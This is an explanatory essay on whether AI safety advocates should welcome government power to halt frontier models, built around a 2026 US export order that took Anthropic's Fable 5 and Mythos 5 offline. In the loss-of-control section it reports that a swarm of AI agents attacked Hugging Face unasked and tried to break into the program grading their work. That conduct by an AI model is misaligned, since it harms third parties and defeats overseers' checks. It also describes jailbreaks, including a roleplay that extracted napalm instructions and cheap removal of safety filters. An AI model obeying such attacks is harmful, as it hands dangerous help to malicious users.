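# Should AI safety advocates welcome government power to halt frontier models?

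## What a power to halt AI models is, and who is arguing about it

A power to halt AI models is a government's ability to stop anyone from training, releasing or using a particular AI model. A government can hold that power under a statute, claim it in an emergency order, or exercise it informally by pressuring a company. People who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe have a reason to want governments to have this power, since only a government can make every company in a country stop. But a government can also use it to halt a harmless model to punish a critic, favour a rival firm or control what information the public gets from models.

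The dilemma became practical on 12 June 2026, when a US export-control order led the AI company Anthropic to withdraw two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from all users. Both were frontier models, meaning that they were among the most capable general-purpose models at the time. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, after the government lifted the restrictions, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The order was awkward for the AI safety community, the researchers, advocates, funders and writers who work to prevent a catastrophe from advanced AI, because many of them had argued for years that governments needed such a power but many also distrust the government that used it.

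### Four ways to stop a model

"Halting AI" can mean stopping training, blocking a release, recalling a model already in use, or restricting the chips and data centres that models need. These powers apply to different people, work at different speeds and have different gaps, so a good argument for one may be a poor argument for another.

Training is the stage at which a developer runs vast quantities of data through specialised chips to produce a model. An order to stop it applies only to the few developers who can pay for a frontier training run. In the US Congress, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would pause all advanced development until a new federal agency has rules in place, with up to 20 years in prison for people who evade the pause. A developer could obey such an order quickly, but finding out that a training run is under way takes longer, so the power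 depends on duties to register and report. The closest comparison is with experimental aircraft. In the United States, a builder needs a special certificate for a test flight, even if the builder regards it as research, because the flight can kill people. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) used that example to argue that a government may have good reason to step in before there is a product. An order to stop training does not affect models that already exist, and a developer in another country need not obey it.

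Blocking a release resembles drug approval, where the maker may not sell a product until it has passed tests. The order binds the developer releasing the model, and its speed depends on the review behind it. A mistaken refusal wastes time and money but is easy to reverse. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that US senators are negotiating a bill that contains this power. But blocking a release doesn't stop thieves from copying the model from the developer's servers, or the developer's own staff from using it in-house. Even a limited release can make a model widely available. Meta let researchers apply for access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and Anderljung and colleagues record that users had posted it on several websites within a week. In-house use matters more now than it did then. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive,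 Amodei (2026), describes models that increasingly help to build their own successors, and a company can use a model this way long before selling it.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can recall it by cutting off every customer at once, which makes recall the fastest of these powers. It is also the one customers feel most directly, since anyone who has built a product on the model loses access the same day. A July 2026 bill would let the US Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A recall cannot reach an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters (the numbers that training produces), because anyone may have kept a copy, and copies do not expire.

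A government can also restrict hardware instead of the models themselves. Such rules bind chip makers, exporters and the firms that build and run data centres. Earlier in 2026 Senator Sanders and other lawmakers proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, explains in an essay on restraining AI development that hardware is an appealing target because the most advanced chips depend on a handful of companies, such as ASML, which makes the machines that print them, and TSMC, which manufactures them. But hardware restrictions affect everyone who needs the chips, whatever they use them for, and take time to work because developers can keep using the chips they already have.

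Hardware rules also miss progress in algorithms, which lets developers get more out of the same chips. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a halted leader in a little over two years, and a developer with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress might well slow during a pause, as he says, though AI systems that do research could also speed it up. The most thorough version of the power would cover research on algorithms too, but it would also be the most dangerous to hand over. A government would need surveillance that Carlsmith finds much scarier than any control on chips to be confident that nobody was carrying on this research in secret.

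People can therefore support one of these powers and reject another. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". But his proposals in the same essay include a government power to block models that fail independent safety tests, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

### The dangers that the power is meant to prevent

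Loss of control means a situation in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. The worry begins with how developers make these systems. They train a model and then test how it behaves, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Anderljung and colleagues described several problems with this: developers cannot state precisely what they want from a model or make sure that it complies, particular abilities can appear suddenly as models grow, and a model may behave differently in tests than in use. A company could therefore end up running a system that is more capable and less obedient than its tests suggested.

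In 2023 that was a forecast, and the same researchers thought that models did not yet have such dangerous abilities. By the autumn of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to, and had tried to break into the program that graded their work. Amodei concedes that the damage was minimal, but he fears that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same disposition could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The incident is good evidence that agents can pursue a goal in ways their developer did not intend. The claim that people would be unable to stop a stronger swarm is an extrapolation by the head of a competing company, though he says that his own models have been involved in similar, milder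 incidents.

A model that follows instructions can still do harm if its user is malicious. Running a finished model costs far less than training it, so many more people could misuse a dangerous model than could build one. Anderljung and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers told a drug-discovery system to look for the most toxic molecules it could find. It listed more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Those researchers were specialists using a specialised tool, but people worry that frontier models might give similar help to someone without training. Developers teach their models to refuse such requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to give answers that its safeguards should block. Anderljung and Korinek (2024), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a shorter article with the same main title as the 2023 paper, describe a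 user who obtained instructions for making napalm by asking ChatGPT to play the user's late grandmother telling a bedtime story. If a model is open-weight, users can remove the safeguards themselves. The same article reports that researchers stripped the safety filters from one of Meta's models for less than $200.

### Why companies might not stop by themselves

A company that believed all this could stop, but its competitors might not. Anderljung and Korinek expected the need to recover training costs to push companies towards wide release, even without adequate safeguards. A company that drops out loses its position, while the others go on creating the danger it wanted to avoid.

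How bad this is depends on the structure of the race. Carlsmith thinks people often mistake it for a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing, whatever the other does. In his counterexample, two countries could build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. The chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, you have a strong reason to rush too. If the rival is holding back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, and you would have to value victory very highly to think that worth it. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, a game in which each player is willing to hold back if the others will.

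If companies are in a stag hunt, they lack assurance that the others will cooperate, and a law that binds them all can provide it. Amodei calls some of the agreements that companies might make among themselves "legally challenging", and these would need government support anyway. But Carlsmith adds that a player who does not believe in the danger will race no matter what the others do. Assurance doesn't change that, so stopping such a player takes compulsion, which is the part of the power that people fear.

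On a rival view, competition itself can make companies safer. In what Amodei calls the "race to the top", job candidates choose the more careful company, and other companies notice and copy its practices. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company has to race towards superintelligence to lead this way, which pushes the others to race too. So far, companies appear to have shown only a little voluntary restraint. Common Dreams reports that Anthropic says it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, whereas Amodei thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

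### The AI safety community and its views of the state

The people who make these arguments have no common organisation. The AI safety community has "no card-carrying members (yet)", according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Safety Community Exists but Its Impact Is Uncertain*. It includes campaigners who want AI development paused, technical researchers who try to make models controllable, policy institutes, staff at the AI laboratories, and quite a few writers with libertarian leanings. These groups overlap. The 2023 paper on frontier regulation had six lead authors, who worked at institutes such as the Centre for the Governance of AI but also at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two of the companies it proposed to regulate. That gives some support to critics who suspect that the industry is writing its own rules.

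The community also disagrees about the danger. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 experts, found that many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by AI systems with their own goals, but it also found more dissent from that view than expected. Extinction has still been the priority. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a long-standing worry among members that attention to job losses or mass surveillance would push extinction risk out of legislation. These priorities affect how people see governments. Someone who thinks extinction is likely may tolerate a lot of bad government to avoid it, while someone who worries more about surveillance will see the same government as one of the dangers.

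Members also bring older convictions to the debate. Carlsmith thinks one of the basic functions of a state is to solve coordination problems that private actors cannot. He would ask AI companies to prove their case at least as thoroughly as builders of nuclear plants or airliners must. He is not especially alarmed by a domestic regulator that can order a halt, because it need not control any AI itself, just as the US aviation authority doesn't build planes.

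Libertarians start from the opposite presumption, that concentrated power usually does harm, but some of them support regulation. A commenter in *Who is advocating for regulations?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues that these libertarians already know regulation centralises power, so a critic would have to show that the added centralisation makes things worse by their own values, even after weighing the risk of extinction. Dean Ball, a policy writer close to the community who argues with it, writes in Hyperdimensional's *Before Leviathan Wakes* that he thinks as a classical liberal, feels as a conservative, and opposes almost all AI regulation. From outside the community, the Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* makes the libertarian objection that the executive can already punish an AI company without a specific statute or published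 rules to constrain it.

People outside the political right also distrust the state. In *The current AI strategic landscape*, a campaigner who has spent a lifetime working on inequality and emissions sees governments and corporations on one side and experts and the public on the other, and expects the fight between them to go too slowly. On this view, the government may be too close to the companies to halt their models, rather than too eager to halt them.

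Views on this power depend as much on beliefs about AI as on beliefs about government. Someone who expects uncontrollable systems within a few years has little to lose from clumsy regulation, while someone who thinks there is more time and the technical problem is easier has to consider that a bad law could become a bigger problem than the AI.

### From the 2023 pause letter to spring 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. Amodei still thinks the idea made little sense at the time, because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling strong ones.

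That July, Anderljung and colleagues proposed something more like ordinary regulation: safety standards, duties to register and report, and means of enforcement, which might include a licence to deploy a frontier model and possibly another to develop one. They thought licences would be excessive for the systems of 2023 and justified only where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and milder rules looked inadequate. They also warned that regulators without expertise could fall under the influence of the companies they oversaw, and that regulation could entrench the largest firms.

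President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of models above a certain threshold of computing power to report their plans and safety tests to the government. Anderljung and Korinek wrote in January 2024 that it was unclear whether officials could intervene at all if they learned that a company was about to release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. They listed some possible legal bases, including the president's emergency powers and the Federal Trade Commission's authority over unfair business practices, but noted that Congress had designed none of them for this purpose.

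The next administration wanted less oversight. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on the first day of his second term, in January 2025. In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and suggested that companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors. In June the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

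The reversal came in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic showed a small number of companies a preview of Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that officials considered it a national security risk. Platformer's column *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, reports that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access from roughly 50 companies to 120, and that officials discussed a formal government review of models before public release. It also reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the renamed institute early access to their models. Critics already feared that licensing would turn into censorship, with officials refusing models they considered "woke" or trading approval for favours.

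They had a reason to worry about Anthropic in particular. After the company refused to let the Pentagon put its models to "all lawful use", the administration tried to label it a supply-chain risk, which bars or discourages government contractors from using a firm's products. The administration was then defending that attempt in court. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) describes it as part of a wider move from laissez-faire to active federal involvement. The order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline followed ten days later.

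## How the US government restricted frontier models in 2026

The first restriction of 2026 came without a legal order. That spring, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access to Mythos, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. An Anthropic spokesperson denied the shortage in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) and said talks about adding organisations were continuing.

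News reports said the White House opposed Anthropic expanding access to its Mythos model. Mowshowitz called this an order in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, though he doubted that the White House had the legal authority to give one. Anthropic complied. It had reasons not to challenge the White House, since the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk in March, and the company and the administration had only recently begun to mend relations, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). The European Union was also pressing Anthropic to let important European firms use the model. Mowshowitz wondered whether officials were worried about security or were punishing the Europeans. Outsiders couldn't tell, because the refusal was informal and came without written reasons.

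### The executive order of 2 June

Trump's order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a pre-release review. They were to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic intelligence, would then decide which models were capable enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. The public might wait longer than 30 days, since the partners would get access first.

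Developers could decline all of this. The order also barred reading its section on frontier models as authority for mandatory licensing. Trump gave up little by including that limit if Just Security is right that he could not lawfully have created a licensing system this way, because he invoked no statute that would support one. A separate clause preserved agencies' existing legal powers, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls this a stark contradiction of the order. The department's action did contradict the policy the order seemed to announce, but it did not violate the order's terms.

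The review is also narrower than many in the AI safety community would want. It measures hacking ability, so a model that hacked poorly but resisted human correction could fall outside it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a shift from the concerns of Biden's order, such as whether AI systems share human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks. It adds that the review could miss dangers if major developers don't take part or if 30 days is too short. The Atlantic Council points out that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, got only a supporting role through its parent agency.

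### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It was the first public model of the Mythos class, and its safeguards stopped it from answering certain questions about cybersecurity and biology, according to Fortune (2026). Mythos 5, the version without those safeguards, went only to trusted organisations. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private testers spent thousands of hours with Anthropic trying to break Fable's safeguards, the company says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

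Researchers at Amazon then reportedly got past some of the safeguards, and the government learned of it. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before it could let any foreign national use either model, anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if it failed to comply, according to a Bloomberg story carried by News Times (2026). The Atlantic Council repeats reports that Anthropic had as little as ninety minutes to act. Anthropic's statement that night did not mention a deadline.

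The order applied to foreign nationals, but Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic said it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that under the export regulations a foreign national is anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States. The R Street Institute notes that officials can trace a physical export by its serial number and visit the place it went to, while a company that sells access to a model over the internet mostly knows an email address and an IP address, which a user can easily disguise. It adds that an American could still have passed the model's answers to a foreigner, which even a perfect nationality check would not have prevented.

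The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mowshowitz's post on the order quotes an OpenAI employee who warned colleagues on visas that they would probably lose access to internal models within a couple of months unless the policy changed. That did not happen, but the fear was reasonable, because frontier developers employ many foreign researchers and the government could have sent any developer the same letter.

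### How access came back

The government let Mythos 5 back first. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that the company could give the model to organisations listed in an annex, and to their foreign staff, without a licence. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that he cited "significant progress" in daily talks. The State of AI, relaying Reuters, puts the number of organisations at more than 100. In the spring the White House had objected to a total of about 120, so it was now approving roughly as many organisations as it had opposed, though the names may have differed. Lutnick did not mention Fable 5, which had safeguards but stayed offline while the more dangerous Mythos 5 returned. This makes some sense if officials trusted the users on the list more than the safeguards.

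Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic said it had worked closely with the government on a new system to detect and block attempts to get past the safeguards. It also agreed to look for and fix security risks in the models, tell the government about malicious activity, and collaborate on future releases, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

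Some of this changed little for Anthropic, which had already tested Fable with the government and was already monitoring users for attacks. The promise to collaborate on releases is harder to assess, since it could mean anything from giving the government advance notice to giving it a veto. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, which suggests he saw it as more than notice. The Atlantic Council adds that Mythos 5 remained confined to approved US organisations. With the licence requirement gone, that limit appears to rest on Anthropic's agreement alone. The two sides negotiated the terms in private, and the government published no explanation that another developer could use as a guide.

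### What Anthropic and the administration say happened

Anthropic argues that the government recalled a model used by hundreds of millions of people because of a minor finding. The letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had supplied only verbal evidence. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration that had found a few simple, already known software flaws. It says other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without anyone bypassing their safeguards. It called the jailbreak narrow. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, though Anthropic expected someone eventually would, because no developer can yet make a model that resists every attempt. Anthropic argued that applying the government's standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

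David Sacks, who led the White House's work on AI until that spring, gave the fullest version of the administration's side. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, he said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had reported the jailbreak, and that Amodei refused when officials asked him to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks considered the flaw serious because Fable was Mythos with guardrails, and Anthropic had publicly warned about what Mythos could do. He thought the company had put a consumer product ahead of safety. He said the administration had acted reluctantly, would lift the control once Anthropic fixed the problem, and was not continuing the Pentagon's quarrel with the company. He presented this as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, so it is not quite an official account, and much of it is second-hand.

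Both sides agree that someone bypassed a safeguard but disagree about how much that mattered. The public evidence somewhat favours Anthropic but is not conclusive. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders backed its view in an open letter, and the government has not published an evaluation that contradicts it. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and it said only that it had reviewed the report it believed to be the basis of the order. If officials had seen something worse, its rebuttal would not address it. Its testing record was also more worrying than its statement suggested. According to Mowshowitz, who cites Anthropic's own documentation for Fable, the British institute had found a substantial jailbreak before the launch and had reported progress towards a universal one. He doubts that this finding prompted the order, because he would expect Anthropic to have reacted very differently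 to a universal jailbreak.

It is even less clear what officials asked Anthropic to do. Sacks says they wanted a fix or a withdrawal. A senior White House official told Politico that the export control came after "begging them for hours to work with us". Another official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, which could refer to the days before or after 9 June. Anthropic did not mention any request in its statement of 12 June. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic could easily have blocked one particular jailbreak over a weekend, but no developer could have ruled out all similar ones. Amodei's refusal therefore looks stubborn if officials asked only for the first, but he had little choice if they asked for the second.

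Officials also gave different reasons for keeping the models offline. The official who spoke to Axios said they had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own computer systems, perhaps within a few weeks. If so, no repair by Anthropic could have ended the shutdown, which contradicts Sacks. The timing is compatible with the official's explanation, since Trump's June order had told agencies to prioritise their cyber defences by 2 July and Lutnick lifted the controls two days before that. But the conditions Lutnick announced were about Anthropic's safeguards and conduct, which fits Sacks's version better.

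Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter on 18 June, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked when officials had first raised their concerns, whether officials had asked the company to pause voluntarily, who had tested the model, and whether unrestricted models could do the same things. Written answers would resolve much of the factual dispute, but they would not show whether officials would have treated a company they liked better the same way.

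### The legal instrument

The order was written, though lawyers who wrote about it disagreed on this. Anthropic reported receiving a letter, and Reuters and Bloomberg each saw a copy. Chamberlain Hrdlicka's *The Off Switch* claims that Anthropic received only verbal notice, and Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* also calls the directive verbal. The confusion probably comes from Anthropic's complaint that the government's evidence was verbal.

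Reporters who had seen Lutnick's letter disagreed about whether it explained the restrictions. Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for them. According to Reuters, in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Miami Herald, 2026), he wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. These reports could both be accurate, because a risk of use by foreign military intelligence is the legal test for this kind of order, and Lutnick could state the test without saying why he thought Anthropic's models met it.

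The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what US companies may send abroad. BIS can put a type of product on a control list. It can also restrict products based on how they will be used, and may then send a single company an "is informed" letter saying that the company now needs a licence for certain transactions. BIS can send the letter confidentially and without warning, which explains how the department could act within days of Amazon's finding.

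Lutnick relied on section 744.22 of the regulations, according to Harvard Law Review. That section covers military-intelligence uses by people from a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but his letter required licences for almost all foreigners, including British civilians. He also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The four House members asked whether the department had first completed the interagency and public-notice process that they said the Act required. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, as S&P Global (2026) reports.

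All of this assumes that using a model counts as exporting it. Under the regulations, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States has made a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Giving a foreign engineer the model's parameters would probably qualify. But an ordinary Fable user sends questions to Anthropic's servers and gets back answers, without ever receiving the parameters. BIS said in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. For these reasons, Harvard Law Review considers it a big stretch to call the exchange a release. If it is not a release, the department had no authority over foreign users inside the United States.

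The government would probably reply that access to a model gives away some of the technology, because foreign laboratories can copy the model's abilities through distillation, in which a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has strengthened this argument, for example by accusing the Chinese company Alibaba of using almost 29 million exchanges to extract Claude's capabilities. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the version of software that users receive and computers run, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct the human-readable source code from it. It is hard to see why the possibility of laborious copying should count for AI models when it doesn't count for other software.

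Other lawyers are more sympathetic to the government's case. Three days after the letter, Rozenshtein (2026) called the legal authority plausible in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. He has also suggested that a model's individual answers might be controlled technology if they contain information that someone needs to build a controlled item. That would solve the problem of release, since users plainly receive the answers, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models and did not mention answers. Loveless finds the government's case persuasive because export law has always covered intangible technology and software, and because it is prudent to stop a dangerous export first and argue about the technical merits later. The second reason is a good one for acting quickly once there is an export, but whether there was one is in dispute.

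The order's legal basis was therefore strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees who worked directly with the parameters, and much weaker for ordinary users. Anthropic complied with all of it. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded every statute that could conceivably support it, according to War on the Rocks. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the court with little to decide. If no court rules on the legal theory behind the order, the next company to receive such a letter will face the same uncertainty and the same threat of criminal penalties if it guesses wrong.

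### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 came back for selected organisations, OpenAI launched its new GPT-5.6 models for only a small group of partners, instead of openly as it had planned. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the change as "bad news" and said that the government had asked for it. The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July, so the request delayed OpenAI's customers by about twelve days. This was much milder than what had happened to Fable's users, because nobody had yet built a product on the new models that they could lose.

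It is unclear how voluntary the delay was. OpenAI described a request, and said that it had shared its partners' participation with the government. Semafor calls them government-approved partners, which implies that officials could have refused some. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the treatment of Anthropic two weeks earlier served as an implicit threat to everyone else. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, published a similar argument on the day of the launch. Its *What Should Be Done* (2026) claims that the June executive order had set up involuntary licensing under a voluntary name. The agreement of two such different organisations is some evidence of pressure, but both are inferring it from the sequence of events. OpenAI may also have shared the government's concern, though it said that this kind of process should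 not become "the long-term default", which suggests that it disliked the arrangement.

The administration was now deciding case by case which frontier models to restrict. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on emerging technology, told Politico that the system was opaque and "almost vibes-based," according to PYMNTS. He blamed earlier dismissiveness about the risks, which he said had left the government without the experts it now needed.

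The framework that Trump had ordered in June could have replaced this improvisation with rules. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reports that it was nearly ready in late July, but that it was still unclear how the review would work, which models it would cover and whether it would really be voluntary. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and kept it secret. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) reports that the White House had no plans to publish it, and that it contains a clause that rules out interpreting it as a restriction on open models after their release. A person familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework relied on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". After the events of June, that is a strong incentive for US companies, but it gives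 Chinese developers little reason to participate.

By 13 October the text was still secret. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers, who has seen it, and whether it bans developers from sharing models with other governments. Such a ban could affect safety as well as diplomacy, because Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable before its launch. Some secrecy may be justified, since details of the hacking tests could help attackers. The Atlantic Council accepts that parts of the process may have to stay classified, but it wants the criteria for restricting a model to be public because companies can't plan around a standard they haven't seen.

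In mid-November 2026 BIS issued a much more orderly rule on remote access, though it applies to chips, not models. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre anywhere will use them to supply more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The rule has a published text, a numerical threshold and a 60-day comment period, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Lutnick's June letter had none of these. But BIS also kept the option of imposing the licence requirement by informing a single party, as it had done with Anthropic. Because the new rule controls the chips themselves, BIS did not have to claim that using a computer from abroad is an export. It had needed to make a similar claim about Fable.

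## The case for welcoming the power even when it is badly used

A few members of the AI safety community were glad about the June order even though they thought officials had handled it terribly. Liron Shapira, who hosts the debate programme Doom Debates, expects people to lose control of AI if companies keep making it more capable. In *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*, he said the government had acted "like a clown show", for bad motives and without considering China or a treaty. He was happy because the government had shown that it could stop a model at all.

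His reaction makes sense if you accept four premises:

1. Only a state can stop every AI company in its territory.
2. States rarely act against AI companies, and many people assume they never will.
3. A first act, however clumsy, shows that action is possible and makes the next one easier.
4. A government can repair a bad procedure later, but a lost chance to stop a dangerous system may not return.

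Together, these claims imply that someone who fears a catastrophe should prefer a badly handled halt to no halt at all. Shapira comes closest to defending the whole argument. Others who saw something good in the order accepted only parts of the argument.

### Who welcomed what

Shapira's claim is mainly about what people think governments might do. He said the order had broken the "Overton window", the range of policies that people take seriously, and that technology companies could no longer think they were untouchable. He did not claim that withdrawing Fable had made anyone safer. The policy he prefers would have left it online, since he wants to pause upgrades to frontier capabilities and let people keep the models they have. Lutnick's order withdrew a finished model but did not forbid Anthropic to train a better one, so the precedent Shapira welcomed is for a different kind of halt from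 the one he wants.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, made a narrower point. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he recalled people saying that the government would never hinder AI, and answered that a ban on superintelligence could come as unexpectedly as the order had. He thought the hard part would be getting world leaders informed enough to act sensibly and in time. You could accept all of this and still think that the order did only harm.

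Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of MIRI, asked people to stop saying that he must be celebrating. He would consider international treaties to stop further AI escalation definitely good, but he called anything short of that complicated. He disliked the order's selectivity and expected someone to overrule it. But he also thought the order weakened the defeatist belief that no government would dare give AI companies orders, and might make investors more nervous about funding ever-bigger models. He cared about where things would end up a year later, which he said was hard to know on the first day.

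A writer who posts as Tenobrus was more torn. Tenobrus wrote that swift government action was, in the abstract, exactly what was needed and might one day save people from a self-improving AI that does not share human aims. But Tenobrus thought that Anthropic's safeguards had been good enough, that officials had misunderstood the evidence, and that this particular government could not be trusted to choose a sane path. Other countries, including US allies, would also conclude from the order that they had to fight for frontier AI of their own.

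The campaign group PauseAI seems to have been more enthusiastic. akmaier writes in *What Really Needs a Pause* that PauseAI treated the restriction as a safety victory in an article and concluded that the world needs more pausing. akmaier objects that the article ignored both the order's exclusion of people by nationality instead of conduct and what defenders lose without the best tools. This is a hostile summary, and the article may have been more careful.

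In The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM #3* (2026), Judd Rosenblatt, who runs the AI firm AE Studio, goes further and blames the critics. He thinks people who work on AI alignment should have been very excited that the government was taking the subject seriously and could act. He suspects political bias. Fewer than 2% of alignment researchers in his firm's surveys were right of centre, and he cites research suggesting that people judge the same argument differently depending on which party it seems to come from. This may explain why some researchers were quick to assume bad faith, but it doesn't explain critics with other politics, such as Adam Thierer. He strongly disagrees with Mowshowitz about AI policy and thinks Anthropic brought regulation on itself, but he still called the order "truly outrageous".

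### What a first halt proves

Only a state can stop every company in its territory, but the June order named one company and left its competitors alone. Adam Gleave, head of the AI safety research firm FAR.AI, told Axios in *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market". Halting a single developer achieves roughly what that developer could have achieved by stopping on its own.

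The belief that states never act was already weaker by June than a year earlier, since the White House had opposed wider access to Mythos that spring. In June, officials showed they were willing to impose larger losses. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #75* reports that Fable had just set the highest score on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult questions, with 53.3% against 45.7% for Anthropic's previous model. Taking it from every customer disproved the view that no government would touch a leading product. Prakash Narayanan, one of the hosts who interviewed Shapira, had less to learn from the order because he had never held that view, calling it "a little bit delusional" for the industry to expect the government to leave it alone.

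The order is good news for people who want a halt if officials act whenever they believe a model is dangerous. If they act against companies they dislike, it is little evidence of whether they would stop a favoured company with a more dangerous model. Either motive would explain what happened on 12 June, so the order alone doesn't show which one officials had. Public support for the order is also hard to interpret. Mowshowitz describes many people who cheered because Anthropic had asked for regulation and so, in their eyes, deserved whatever it got. Those people might not support a halt aimed at a company they liked.

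Mowshowitz also answered Shapira directly, paraphrasing him as wanting such actions so much that he was happy with the precedent even if the implementation was spiteful and extremely stupid. Shapira's own wording was milder, but he said "that's exactly right" when his other host, Nathan Labenz, offered a similar summary. Mowshowitz disagreed because he thinks people should assume by default that bad acts will have bad results, even though some turn out well by luck. He argued that the government had taken a step towards ordering laboratories around while apparently not knowing what a jailbreak was, and that it had cut off its allies when safety called for coordination. He admitted that the order had some good aspects and that it was too soon to tell how it would turn out.

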